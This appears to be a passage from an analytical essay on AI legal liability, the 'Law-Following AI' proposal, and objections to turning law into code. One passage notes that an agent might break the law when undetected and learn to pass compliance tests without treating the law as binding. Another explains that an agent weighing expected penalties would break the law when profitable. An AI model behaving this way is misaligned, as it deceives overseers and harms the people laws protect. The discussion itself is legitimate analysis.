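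One proposal would make the standard of care measurable by treating an AI system's behavior as unreasonable if it causes injuries at a higher rate than the average for all actors doing the same activity, human and AI combined. Suppose people drive 90 million miles with four injuries per million miles, and AI systems drive 10 million with one per million. The combined rate is 3.7. If each group drives half the miles, the combined rate falls to 2.5, so the standard becomes stricter as safer systems spread. This works for countable injuries, but hidden market manipulation may never appear in the statistics.

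Liability affects a controller only through the people who build and run it. If they add the expected penalty to its objective, it will break the law whenever the expected gain exceeds the expected penalty. For example, if a scheme earns €1 million and regulators catch one in ten such schemes, any penalty below €10 million leaves the scheme profitable on average. A cautious operator should therefore treat a prohibition as a hard limit, even if the expected fine is small.

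Insurance can weaken the incentive further. The workshop's proceedings report doubts that insurers can price or reduce the risks of AI, since insurance seems to have done little to improve security practices against cyberattacks. Government agencies are even harder to deter, because legal immunity often protects officials and damages come out of public funds.

Under a British law from 2018, the insurer pays when a car causes an accident while driving itself, so victims may receive compensation without having to prove fault. But in *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026), Anthony Gold doubts that the law covers the self-driving taxis that began carrying passengers in London in September 2026. A safety driver supervises them, and the law applies only when nobody needs to monitor the car.

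### AI systems designed to follow the law

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes making obedience to the law a basic part of an AI agent's design. Such an agent would refuse illegal orders and would not use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. If an operator told it to maximize a battery's revenue, it would look for lawful ways to do so.

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that earlier scholars imagined coding a small, fixed set of rules into machines because computers couldn't interpret ordinary legal language. Current models can already reason about statutes with some reliability and search for new judgments. The researchers expect future agents to be able to consult lawyers in hard cases, and they think the argument for law-following agents is strongest in government. Officials may refuse an unlawful order out of conscience or fear of prison, whereas an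 AI agent merely loyal to its superiors would carry it out.

They also prefer law to morality as a guide for AI. Elected legislatures make laws, the main legal sources are public, and courts can settle disputes about what a law means. Moral principles have no comparable procedure.

Critics at the workshop asked how such an agent should interpret the law. A textualist follows the wording, while a purposivist also considers what the rule is meant to achieve. A textualist agent might have approved the JP Morgan offers that satisfied every numerical limit, while a purposivist one might have refused them. A purposivist agent could also refuse lawful trades if it misunderstood a rule's purpose. The developer has to choose one approach or combine them.

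Participants also disputed the proposal to place legal duties on the agents themselves without giving them rights. Some feared that this would draw attention away from the developers. Others thought it unworkable, because a fair decision about whether an agent broke the law might require a right to a defence or an appeal. In reply, the proceedings cite *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) on existing types of entities that have only a few rights and duties.

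The technical difficulty is making an agent obey the law when it could gain from breaking it unnoticed. *Superintelligence and Law* distinguishes an agent that only behaves lawfully from one that treats the law as binding, and says it is an open question whether researchers can build the second kind. Tests may not reveal the difference, because agents can learn to pass them without treating the law as binding.

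A law-following agent can handle vague terms that a formula can't express, but nobody can currently prove that it will comply with them. An operator could use formulas to limit the equipment from second to second and a law-following agent to review the next day's market offers, but the proof would cover only the limits set by the formulas.

### The case against code-driven law

Some legal scholars object to turning law into code even when the translation is accurate. Mireille Hildebrandt, who led the COHUBICOL project, argues that the law's dependence on written text protects people. People have to interpret a text before they can apply it, so those affected can argue for another reading. With code, the programmer settles the interpretation in advance and the computer applies it automatically. Hildebrandt warns that this freezes the future, because the programmer's choices also govern cases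 the programmer never considered.

Laurence Diver makes the related argument that ordinary law leaves a delay between a rule and its enforcement, during which people can hesitate, disobey or go to court. Code can remove this delay, and users often can't see the rule it applied. Diver calls the resulting attitude "computational legalism", in which people must simply obey rules they can't question.

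These objections are strongest when a government applies code to citizens, as Australia did with Robodebt, and weaker when a power plant operator uses code to restrict its own equipment. There, the written law still applies to the operator, and a court can reject its interpretation. An overly strict formula mainly costs the operator money.

They become stronger again when the code affects people who did not help write it. If every battery operator in a region adopted the same interpretation of a duty to supply power, that interpretation would in effect be the law for customers, even if a court might have read the duty differently. A controller that acts within a second leaves customers no time to object beforehand. Operators can partly make up for this by publishing the interpretation before they use it, so that customers and the regulator can challenge it, and by keeping logs that a court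 can examine.
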